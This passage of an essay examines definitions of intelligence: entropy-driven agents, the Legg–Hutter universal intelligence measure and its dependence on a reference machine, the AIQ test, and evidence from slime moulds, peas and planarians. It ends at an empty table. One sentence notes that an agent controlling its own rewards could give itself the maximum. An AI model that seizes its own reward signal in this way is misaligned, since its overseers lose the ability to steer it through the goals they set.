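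In this account, animals seek rewards such as food so that they can keep moving, whereas in the usual account of curiosity they explore because it helps them find rewards. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that simulated agents hid from and looked for one another and showed a basic form of altruism. They also describe a simulated cart that "danced", swinging its pole in varied ways without letting it fall. They prove that the entropy of paths is the only measure that meets a set of intuitive conditions, including that the variety of successive steps should add up.

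The proof supports the choice of measure if one accepts that variety is the aim. The behaviour still depends on the world, as Kappen objected in the case of causal entropic forces. If every state offered the same number of actions and none were fatal, an agent with β set to 0 could do no better than act at random. It behaves purposefully because some states offer fewer actions or none, and the experimenter decides which states those are.

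Later work has compared this principle with its rivals. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that the agents seem to have goals because they maximize variety over the long term, which keeps them from maximizing it at every step. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares active inference, the part of Friston's theory that deals with action, with a version of the principle in which the agent acts on its beliefs. It finds that both combine a drive to explore with a drive to stay within safe limits, but in fundamentally different ways.

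### Why opposite objectives can look alike

SMiRL lowers the entropy of the states an agent visits, while maximum occupancy raises the entropy of the paths still open to it. A nearly empty Tetris board can be good for both objectives because it is familiar and leaves room for many different moves. A full board is bad for both if filling it leads to unfamiliar states and leaves nowhere to put the next piece. When failure is easy and disruptive, both objectives favour avoiding it, which takes skill.

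Seeking familiar states and seeking varied futures lead to different behavior when nothing threatens the agent. Someone standing still in a hall with eight doors visits only one state, so the entropy of the states visited is zero. The choice of door, however, offers up to 3 bits of variety. In a quiet, locked cell, both quantities are zero. An agent that only wants familiar states therefore has no reason to prefer the hall to the cell, while one that wants varied futures prefers the hall and will then start using the doors.

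The experiments also differ in what the researchers supplied.

| Experiment | Objective | World | Description of the state | Time limit or horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL | Make states familiar | Games and simulated bodies that go wrong without action | Board cells, reduced screen images, or joints and velocities | 500 steps in Tetris and *Doom*, even after a failure |
| Maxwell's demon agents | Make beliefs familiar, with a bonus for uncertainty | Moving objects that the agent can stop or shoot | Beliefs learned from images, with help from a separate explorer | 100 to 500 steps |
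| DishBrain | None; the theory predicts that neurons avoid unpredictable input | Pong, with noise after a miss | Pulses on eight electrodes | 20 minutes |
| Causal entropic forces | Make future paths more varied | Simulated carts, disks, walls and tubes | Positions of chosen objects | A fixed τ |
| Maximum occupancy | Make future actions and states more varied | Simulated worlds with fatal states | States and actions, weighted by β and α | A discount γ, with nothing to gain after death |

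Both objectives produce skilled behaviour only in combination with a rule about failure that a person chose. In Tetris and *Doom*, SMiRL learned to play well only when failure did not end the episode, because otherwise its objective favoured losing quickly. Maximum occupancy relies on the opposite rule. Its agents avoid death because death ends everything they could still do. If the rules were exchanged, the SMiRL agent could escape further surprise by dying, and the maximum occupancy agent would lose its main incentive to survive.

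## Success at complex goals in complex environments

Each entropy-driven agent needed a world that researchers had set up to suit its objective. Other definitions are meant to avoid depending on any one world or goal by considering how well a system does across many. In 2006 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". The physicist Max Tegmark, in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), defined it as the ability to accomplish complex goals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew on the work of psychologists and AI researchers to reach a similar definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

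Like the definitions based on order, these do not mention neurons or any other material. Unlike them, they leave out entropy and energy.

The three disagree about whether intelligence is a single number. Tegmark thinks there is no sensible answer to whether a program that only plays chess is more intelligent than one that only plays Go. He would call a third program more intelligent than both if it were at least as good at every goal and better at one. Legg and Hutter wanted a single number for every system, so they had to combine results from different environments.

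### The Legg–Hutter measure

On each turn, as in reinforcement learning, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

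The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ), the agent's value in that environment, is the total reward it can expect to collect there.

Which agent collects more total reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per turn from the start, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 per turn and then earns 1.0. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to pick a time limit or a discount rate, because for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. They instead include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own reward schedule, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

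K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also rely on it. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Anyone who expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which carry the most weight in the sum.

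The weighting is also meant to reward good judgement over luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering yes wins the note, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the 13th. A sensible player who doesn't know this soon says yes every time. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no to the 13th and survive. The sensible player should still score higher over all environments, because a game with a special rule for the 13th note usually takes a longer program than one without it, and so gets less weight.

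The formula gives a plausible ranking of simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores low, because it does well only at chess. A simple learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. A learner that also remembers its last two turns scores higher still, because it can discover that an environment rewards alternating between two actions.

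Planning ahead raises the score further. In one environment, an agent at the bottom of a slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and earns 16 times what resting would have earned on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward keeps resting, even though climbing and sliding earns about five times as much over the two turns.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score, though no computer could run it exactly. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

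### Intelligence at any price

Several of the order-based measures divide achievement by energy, and Yudkowsky's definition requires efficiency. Legg and Hutter consider such a condition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every system faces them and the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, they say, it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

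Universal intelligence favors agents that learn from fewer turns, because they usually collect more reward. But it doesn't penalize the use of computation, memory or energy, so an enormous table of precomputed answers could count as highly intelligent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, in a version of the measure that gives later rewards less weight, a table that copies AIXI's actions for long enough and then repeats one action forever can score arbitrarily close to AIXI.

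Legg and Hutter accept this and say they "simply do not care" how an agent produces its behaviour, but *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* gives a lookup table a low score because of its length. The disagreement is over whether intelligence is the ability to succeed by any means or only with a compact mechanism. Legg and Hutter's position suits someone who wants to know what a machine can do, though it gives no reason to find a successful lookup table impressive.

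Their measure also handles the freezing pond without calculating entropy. The pond behaves the same whatever rewards follow, so it scores like any agent that ignores its surroundings. That score should usually be low, but it is not zero, because some environments give a reward whatever the agent does and others happen to reward exactly what the pond does.

### A ranking that reverses

The weights depend on the reference machine, because the same environment may need a short program on one machine and a long one on another. Suppose there are only three environments, and an agent gets a value of 1 in each environment it has mastered and 0 in the others. Agent A has mastered only the first, and agent B the other two.

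| Reference machine | Complexity of environment 1 | Complexity of environment 2 | Complexity of environment 3 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 2 bits | 4 bits | 10 bits | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Second machine | 5 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0.031 | 0.375 |

On the first machine, A scores 2⁻², or 0.25, and B scores 2⁻⁴ + 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.063. On the second, A scores 2⁻⁵, or about 0.031, and B scores 2⁻² + 2⁻³, or 0.375. Although neither agent has changed, A is about four times as intelligent as B on the first machine, and B is 12 times as intelligent as A on the second.

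Changing the machine changes the length of a string's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for a long string, since 100 bits make little difference to a description of a million bits. In universal intelligence, however, complexity is an exponent, so each bit saved doubles an environment's weight. The third environment needs seven fewer bits on the second machine, which multiplies its weight by 128. A saving of 100 bits would multiply it by about 10³⁰.

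Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the ranking of agents could depend on the choice of machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that the effect has essentially no limit unless the choice of machine is restricted in some way.

One of their proofs needs only a single decision:

1. Take AIXI as defined for an ordinary reference machine, and find the first action it would take.
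2. Define an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever ("hell") and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever ("heaven").
3. Choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all environments in their original proportions.

On the new machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999. The new machine need not differ much from the old one, because dividing every other weight by a thousand is equivalent to making every other program about ten bits longer.

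The proof also works in the opposite direction. For any policy that a computer can follow, some reference machine makes that policy almost the most intelligent possible by giving most of the weight to an environment that penalizes every departure from it. If the policy is to do nothing, the frozen pond would come close to the top score. For agents with a fixed lifetime, some reference machine even gives all agents the same score. Every program for that machine begins with a key that swaps some of the agent's actions for others, and across all possible keys the agent's choices make no difference to its score.

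A badly chosen machine can also make AIXI perform badly, since AIXI uses the same weights as its initial beliefs. If it starts out nearly certain that any departure from a policy leads to hell, it may never try anything else, and so never find out that it was wrong. In Leike and Hutter's example, the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, so AIXI gets only a third of its predictions right, which is worse than tossing a coin. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

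### Looking for a neutral machine

Defenders of the measure can answer that these machines are contrived and that nobody would choose one. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without already having a natural one to compare it with. One could require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and some standard machine. But then the standard machine needs a justification, and the heaven-and-hell example shows that adding just ten bits to every other program can reverse the ranking.

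Markus Müller tried to find natural machines without starting from a standard one. His method resembles a random walk from machine to machine, in which a step is more likely if a short program lets one machine simulate the other. If the proportion of time spent at each machine settled, those proportions could serve as neutral weights. Müller found that they never settle, so this method provides no neutral choice.

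Another reply is to restrict the environments. Heaven and hell cause trouble because one early action has permanent results. Leike and Hutter note an exception to their negative results for environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, if it values the distant future enough. In these environments, the agent that is best by its own initial weights eventually performs as well as possible, whatever those weights were. This restriction increases objectivity, but only about eventual performance. It also excludes irreversible events, such as an animal's death or a bridge's collapse, which are possible in most of the world.

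The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed with Neus Minaya-Collado, restricts the problems to sequences of letters. One problem is to find the letter that follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Each question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the alternatives, which makes the result less sensitive to the reference machine. People have taken the test with reasonable results. Legg and Hutter object that it measures only passive prediction, since the person or machine taking it never has to act or explore.

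Michael Timothy Bennett later argued that the mistake is to treat intelligence as a property of software. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), he points out that what a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so a claim about a program's intelligence is also a claim about its interpreter. He calls separating the two "computational dualism", by analogy with mind-body dualism, and proposes to treat the agent as part of its environment.

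Bennett also prefers a different version of Occam's razor, which favours the weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest. The weakest hypothesis rules out as little as possible while still fitting the evidence. The length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in, whereas its weakness depends on what it allows. This explains well why program length was a poor basis for an objective measure. But weakness also depends on which distinctions the system can draw. Bennett takes the system's body and surroundings to fix these distinctions, so his measure is objective only if there is one correct description of both.

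### No free lunch

Giving every environment the same weight is not a workable way to avoid the choice of machine, because all search methods would then score the same. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that every search method performs equally well when averaged equally over all possible problems of a certain kind.

For example, an agent that predicts each bit of a three-bit sequence makes 24 predictions across the eight possible sequences. One agent always predicts that the next bit will match the previous one, and another always predicts that it will differ. Both start by guessing 0. Each agent gets exactly 12 predictions right, as would any other, because whatever an agent has seen so far, half of the sequences still possible continue with 0 and half with 1.

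The agents' scores differ only if some sequences count for more than others. The agent that expects repetition wins if 000 and 111 have most of the weight, and the other agent wins if 010 and 101 do. Bruce Edmonds argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that it does not apply, because they do not weight environments equally. They are right, but this means that their ranking comes from the weights, and an agent scores well because its expectations suit the environments with the most weight.

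Equal weights do not work when there are infinitely many environments. If every environment had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity, and a weight of zero would give every agent a score of zero.

Tegmark's rule compares two systems without weighing one goal against another. But if the rule covers every computable environment, a theorem of Leike and Hutter shows that it can't rank either of two agents above the other if they ever act differently in the same situation. Some environment leads them to that situation and afterwards gives full reward for the first agent's action and none for the second's. Another environment does the reverse, so neither agent is at least as good as the other everywhere.

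Tegmark's rule can still rank two programs on a list of goals such as chess, Go and translation, but somebody has to choose the list. A general measure therefore has to favour some environments, by giving them more weight or leaving others out. The main question is whether anyone can justify that preference.

### Simple worlds, outside rewards and an uncomputable sum

A drawback of Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is that complex tasks hardly affect the score. If the shortest program for chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to an agent's score. An agent would gain far more by learning that a certain button always gives a reward. This is partly intentional, since Legg and Hutter want a narrow specialist to score low, but law and surgery would presumably require much longer programs than chess and so count even less.

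Different weights would only change the level of complexity at which this problem appears. The weights must have a finite total, so a finite number of environments will always account for nearly all of it, and environments beyond some level of complexity can make almost no difference to the score. A measure that covers all computable environments therefore cannot follow Goertzel's wording by giving more and more credit as complexity rises.

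*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a practical version of this objection. Some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with a lot of knowledge about it. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. An agent can be the most intelligent on average over all computable worlds and still be dangerous in this one.

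Another difficulty, as McCane observed, is that somebody has to specify the rewards from outside. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe contains no reward signal, and that people interpret events as good or bad internally, as with the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with full control of its rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between agent and environment, but they include it in the environment for simplicity. Their measure averages over all computable reward schemes, so it does not favour human goals directly. It also leaves out any goals the agent already has. A bird that knows how to survive the winter gets no credit for it in an environment that rewards something else.

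Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that some intelligent behaviour, such as generating images, has no clear environment or reward. Ng instead defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones, and treats reward-seeking as one facet of this. Legg and Hutter could fit image generation into their formula by describing it as an environment in which a judge scores each picture, but the judge's taste would then determine the score.

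The measure also cannot be calculated exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any pattern. No finite set of tests can establish that a sequence has no pattern, but the definition is still better than any such set, because someone could design a regular sequence that passed every test in it. This is a good defence of an ideal that nobody can compute, but it does not answer Leike and Hutter, since each reference machine gives a different ideal.

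### Estimating the score

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. It estimates the sum by trying an agent in randomly generated environments:

1. The software writes a random program in BF, a very small programming language with eight basic commands.
2. It discards the program if it never reads the agent's actions, never produces output or runs for too long.
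3. The agent interacts with the program for a fixed number of turns. The first symbol that the program writes on each turn is the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the next is the observation.
4. The software runs the program again with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.
5. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over many such programs.

The method samples long programs less often than short ones, so it weights environments by complexity without having to calculate the complexity of each one. This saves a great deal of computing. In the C-test, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

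Legg and Veness compared six agents, testing most of them on 10,000 programs. With 100,000 turns per program, the agents finished in the order that Legg and Veness expected. The random agent came last, followed by one that only tracked the average reward of each action. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation, came next. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI did less well against the others because it learned slowly. Giving it more time to plan consistently raised its score, but letting it remember a longer history stopped helping after a point.

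The ranking of the agents held under several changes to the machine, such as using a different number of symbols or swapping the order of reward and observation. Legg and Veness call this a single data point, since all these machines were versions of BF. That the agents ranked in the expected order is also weak evidence that AIQ measures intelligence, because Legg and Veness had chosen agents whose order they could predict.

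Vadinský repeated the experiment in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). The simpler agents' results closely matched the original ones, but MC-AIXI's did not. Contrary to the original report, changing the number of available actions also made some difference. Vadinský considers the test reliable overall, but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (2024), Vadinský and Zeman applied the test to two methods that train neural networks by reinforcement learning. Given enough training, these reached about the same maximum AIQ as Q-learning, but the scores differed greatly after short training. Either the three methods are about equally intelligent in the long run, or the environments are too simple to separate them.

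People might do badly on such a test. Legg and Hutter had already suggested that humans might not have much higher universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. When Legg and Veness looked at BF programs of about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them.

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's *Measuring universal intelligence* proposed a universal test for people, animals and machines. In a related experiment with small environments of three, six or nine states, people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in those environments suited the algorithm. If so, the test was no more neutral than one that suits people. If the test was instead neutral, its results imply that a person is no more intelligent than a short table-based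 algorithm. Few people would then accept it as a measure of intelligence, and it would fail Carnap's requirement of similarity to the ordinary concept.

New general tests continue to appear, such as *AGITB* (2025), which consists of fourteen elementary tests based on forecasting the next input in a stream of signals. It does not estimate a Legg–Hutter score, so it does not show how current systems would rank on one. Developers usually compare large language models by their benchmark results, or by an index that combines them.

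### Whether "complex" needs a judge

Goertzel and Tegmark use the word "complex" without saying how to measure it. Chen warns that a definition may be imprecise if it relies heavily on words such as "broad", "deep" or "complex", because people can interpret them as they like. Even within computer science, complexity may mean the time or memory an algorithm needs, or the number of layers in a neural network.

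Kolmogorov complexity gives "complex" an exact meaning, but that meaning differs from what people mean by a complex goal. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment, with a rich structure, that gives every agent the maximum reward whatever it does. Similarly, a door that opens only to a particular random code of 1,000 digits takes a program of more than 3,000 bits to describe, because the program has to contain the code. Someone who has been given the code can open the door without any intelligence.

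Legg and Hutter suggest that a problem is difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. This handles the environment that always gives reward, but not the door, whose solution is the long code. It also underrates the difficulty of chess. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. The program is not much longer than the rules, so by this standard playing perfectly is hardly more difficult than playing legally. Chess is hard because that search would take an enormous amount of time, which universal intelligence leaves out. Leonid Levin's version of complexity, which the C-test uses, also counts running time. A definition that rewards success at difficult goals may therefore need to include running time, which Legg and Hutter call superfluous.

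Some comparisons of complexity hold on every reasonable machine. Suppose that switching between any two such machines changes a program's length by at most 100 bits. If two environments have complexities of 1,000 and 10 bits on one machine, the first is more complex on all of them. If the complexities are 60 and 10 bits, the order may reverse on another machine. The order is certain to hold only if the complexities differ by more than 200 bits.

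The score depends mainly on the simplest environments, where differences in complexity are small and the order can change. Comparisons of complexity are most objective when the differences are large, but those differences barely affect the score.

If a definition names no reference machine, readers will probably judge complexity by what they find hard. Memorizing long lists and doing arithmetic once seemed clear signs of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter point out that both are now trivial for a machine. Walking across a crowded room seems simple to most adults, but engineers found it much harder to automate than arithmetic. A definition that relies on the word "complex" can therefore still depend on a human standard. François Chollet, who designs tests for AI systems, openly adopts such a standard by measuring machines against the range of tasks people can do.

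## Definitions modelled on neurons and the evidence from organisms without them

A definition of intelligence can also be anthropocentric because of the material it requires. If "intelligence" means whatever brains do, then slime moulds, plants and evolution are not intelligent, and no experiment could show otherwise. Under that definition, an ant colony isn't intelligent either, because only the individual ants have brains.

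The charge of anthropocentrism applies here only if intelligence is defined as requiring neurons. It does not apply to the empirical claim that every system that has so far learned and solved new problems has had neurons, which a plant that learned would refute.

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) names two opposite mistakes that people make about AI. "Mind blindness" is dismissing a system's psychological organization because the system isn't biological, and "mind projection" is inferring a human-like inner life from fluent behaviour alone. People can make similar mistakes about organisms without neurons, such as slime moulds.

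### Who ties intelligence to a nervous system

Researchers in basal cognition study learning, memory and decision-making in living things without brains. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, defend this work and trace the habit of tying cognition to nervous systems back to the naturalist Lamarck. They agree that the concept of cognition needs some limits but object to making it mean "Whatever brains do here on Earth". Levin and Dennett's earlier essay, *Cognition all the way down* (2020), describes biologists who readily speak of functions such as capturing prey but don't take this to imply that cells have purposes.

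The sceptics whom Chis-Ciure and Levin answer do not simply define cognition as requiring neurons. The philosopher Fred Adams argues that cognition requires representations that meet three conditions, none of which involves neurons. They must be about something, present it in a particular way, and be capable of being wrong. As an example of the second condition, a tenant who is avoiding her landlord may greet him at a bus stop because she doesn't know who he is. She represents the man, but not as her landlord. Adams thinks that people who credit cells with "learning" or "memory" are stretching these words.

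Carrie Figdor's objection comes closer to requiring a particular substrate. She argues that biologists identify a trait partly by its evolutionary history and the structures that carry it out. Bees and bats both fly, but their wings evolved separately and are different traits. On this view, similar behaviour is not enough to show that a bacterium has the same capacity for memory as a mouse. Figdor's requirement is not anthropocentric, because she gives a reason for it.

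A third objection comes from a review by Loy and colleagues, which found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms have clear limitations and that some results have not replicated. The charge that definitions exclude other systems in advance therefore applies more to an old habit of speech than to these critics.

### A slime mould and the Tokyo railways

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no neurons that can grow large enough to cover a dish. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it fill a small maze and placed food at two points. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and left a tube along the shortest route between the food sources. Unlike a rat, which has to try one passage at a time, the slime mould already occupied every passage and only had to withdraw from the wrong ones.

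Tero, Takagi and colleagues, in *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design*, gave the slime mould a harder problem. They placed 36 pieces of food in the positions of cities around Tokyo and the slime mould at Tokyo itself. It spread over most of the available area, then thinned out into a network of tubes that connected the food. In some runs the researchers lit the areas that represented mountains and water, because the organism avoids bright light.

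A good network is short, offers direct routes and survives the loss of a link. Tero and colleagues compared the slime mould's networks and the real railways with the shortest network that joins all the cities. The railways were about 1.8 times as long as this minimum, and the slime mould's networks averaged 1.75 times over 21 runs. The average travel distance between cities was the same in both. The railways were more robust, since a single broken link would cut off part of the rail network in 4% of cases, compared with 14% for the slime mould's networks grown under the light pattern and 20% for those grown without it.

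Tero and colleagues point out that most transport networks grew without a clear overall plan, so matching the railways is less impressive than matching an engineer's best design would be.

They also reproduced the behaviour with a simple rule, in which each tube widens when fluid flows through it and shrinks otherwise:

dD/dt = |Q|^γ / (1 + |Q|^γ) − D

D is how easily the tube carries fluid, Q is the flow through it, and γ controls how sharply the tube responds to flow. With γ at 1.8, a tube with a steady flow of 1 settles at D = 0.5. A tube with a fifth of that flow settles at about 0.05, a tenth of the capacity. Tubes with high flow therefore take over from those with low flow. With suitable settings, the simulation balanced robustness and length better than either the slime mould or the railways did.

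A simple rule can produce a good network without any part of the system representing the network or comparing alternatives. This does not show that the slime mould lacks intelligence, since neurons may also follow simple rules. The experiment is strong evidence that an organism can solve a hard design problem without neurons. It is weaker evidence of the flexibility people usually associate with intelligence, because the food stayed in place and the same local process worked throughout.

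### Do peas learn?

Evidence of learning would be more significant, because learning lets an individual adapt to conditions that evolution did not prepare it for. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) reported that garden peas can learn to associate two stimuli, as Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a sound with food.

Each pea seedling grew in the dark at the base of a Y-shaped tube, with a fan and a lamp at the top. Peas grow towards light, but moving air does not affect their direction. For three days the researchers turned on the fan an hour before the lamp, three times a day, switching arms between sessions. The fan and lamp were always in the same arm for some plants and in opposite arms for the others. On the fourth day the lamps stayed off. Plants without a fan all grew into the arm where they had last received light. For the remaining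 plants, the researchers placed the fan so that, based on the plants' training, light should appear in the opposite arm from last time. About two-thirds of these plants grew towards that arm.

In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, Markel (2020) repeated the experiment with more plants. The person who scored the results took no other part in the experiment, and the plants were in random order.

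| Training | Plants in the original (with fan, without fan) | p-value in the original | Plants in the replication (with fan, without fan) | p-value in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and lamp in the same arm | 13, 10 | 0.0027 | 61, 60 | 0.335 |
| Fan and lamp in opposite arms | 13, 9 | 0.0017 | 42, 40 | 0.387 |

A p-value of 0.335 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time. Markel therefore found no evidence of learning.

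The replication does not show that peas can't learn, however. In Markel's experiment, plants without a fan only slightly favoured the arm where they had last received light. The test detects learning by checking whether the fan draws plants away from that arm, so it works poorly if they have little tendency to grow there. Markel also used a different variety of pea and excluded about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

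Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that the protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel (2020) answered in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* that the differences between the experiments could not explain the failure. As of June 2020, Markel knew of no successful replication. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review of earlier studies, mostly from the 1960s, which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results. The claim that peas can learn is therefore interesting but lacks reliable support.

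Other plant behaviour is not in doubt. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* describes how a wounded thale cress plant sends a wave of calcium to distant organs, which then prepare their defences. The plant can also distinguish the vibrations of a chewing insect from other vibrations. According to the review, most of the dispute over plant intelligence is about whether to call such findings cognition, since both sides accept the findings. That is a fair description of the dispute over calcium waves, but the pea finding is itself disputed.

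### Flatworms that rebuild their heads

Levin's laboratory studies planarians, flatworms that can regrow missing parts of their bodies. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues briefly disturbed the electrical signals between cells in pieces of worm, and a constant proportion of the pieces grew two heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that a treated worm may look like a normal one-headed worm and still produce two-headed worms if it is later cut up. They conclude that the electrical pattern is a memory of the body the worm should build, which can differ from the body it has.

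They offer this as an answer to Adams, since the pattern represents something that isn't yet the case and can lead to mistakes. The answer is only partial, because a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 15 degrees also stores a state that differs from the present one. The experiment shows that the tissue stores a target that researchers can change, but it doesn't show that the tissue can represent the same thing in two different ways, as the tenant does with her landlord.

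Planarians also have neurons. Sandmann, Vogg and colleagues (2011), in *The head-regeneration transcriptome of the planarian Schmidtea mediterranea*, note that planarians regrow a functional brain along with the head, normally in less than a week. The case for intelligence outside the brain rests on what the rest of the body does after losing its head.

Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, kept planarian worms in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium in and out of cells. The worms were unlikely to have met this problem in their evolution. About 83% lost their heads within 72 hours. The worms then grew new heads that could tolerate barium, which were complete by day 37. The tolerance disappeared after 30 days in fresh water, so it did not come from a permanent genetic change.

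### Measuring search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin use this experiment to illustrate a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on neurons. They start from William James's idea that intelligence is reaching a fixed goal by variable means, and treat the pursuit of a goal as a search through a space of possible states. The space has five components: the states, the available moves, the constraints on those moves, a way of evaluating states, and a limit on how far ahead the system looks. Search efficiency is then

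K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_agent is the average cost for the system to reach its goal, and τ_blind is the average cost for a random walk in the same space. If a random walk needs 1,000 steps and the system needs 10, K is 2. A system that does no better than chance has a K of zero. If a task has independent stages and its overall cost ratio is the product of theirs, the K for the whole task is the sum of the K values for the stages. The definition allows cost to be energy, but both of the paper's worked cases use time.

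The first case is an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, that follows a chemical signal to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate how long a random walk would take by dividing the square of the distance by the cell's diffusion coefficient, 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. This gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the amoeba's actual time at about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster than a random walk and has a K of about 2.2 to 2.3.

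The second case is the worm in barium, in which about 2,700 gene transcripts differed in activity once it had adapted. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that adapting requires changing one particular set of ten. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new set every 30 hours, trying them all would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years, or 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm adapted in 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

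### How blind is the blind search?

Both results depend on the random search chosen as the baseline, a problem that also affects optimization power. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge this, writing that K is "only as good as the null model", and describe their own assumptions as conservative.

They show that reasonable changes to the formula lower the amoeba's K by only about 0.3. But the formula leaves out the size of the dish, and a random walker in a larger dish spends more time far from the food. If the dish is two millimetres across, with a 20-micrometre-wide patch of food at the centre, and the amoeba starts 100 micrometres from the centre, a random walk takes about 23 days on average to reach the food, and K rises to 4.3 even though the amoeba does nothing differently.

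The time given for the amoeba is also doubtful. According to the paper, the cell extends itself by about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. At that rate it would need about 500 seconds to cover 100 micrometres, and K would be about 1.5.

A deeper difficulty is that a sinking grain of silica has a higher K than the amoeba. A grain two micrometres across, twice as dense as water, sinks 100 micrometres in about 46 seconds. By the same formula, random jostling by water molecules would take about 45,000 seconds to move it that far, so its K is 3. Counting gravity as a constraint that also acts on the random walk would bring the grain's K down to zero, but that leaves unexplained why the amoeba's response to the chemical belongs to its search policy and not to the constraints. James's definition suggests an explanation, since an amoeba may find a way round an obstacle and a grain won't, but the calculation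 for the amoeba includes no obstacle.

The worm's score is even more sensitive. The next table repeats the calculation with different numbers of genes but keeps the stem cells, cycle time and 37-day period the same.

| Genes to choose from | Genes that must change | Time for blind search | K |
|---|---|---|---|
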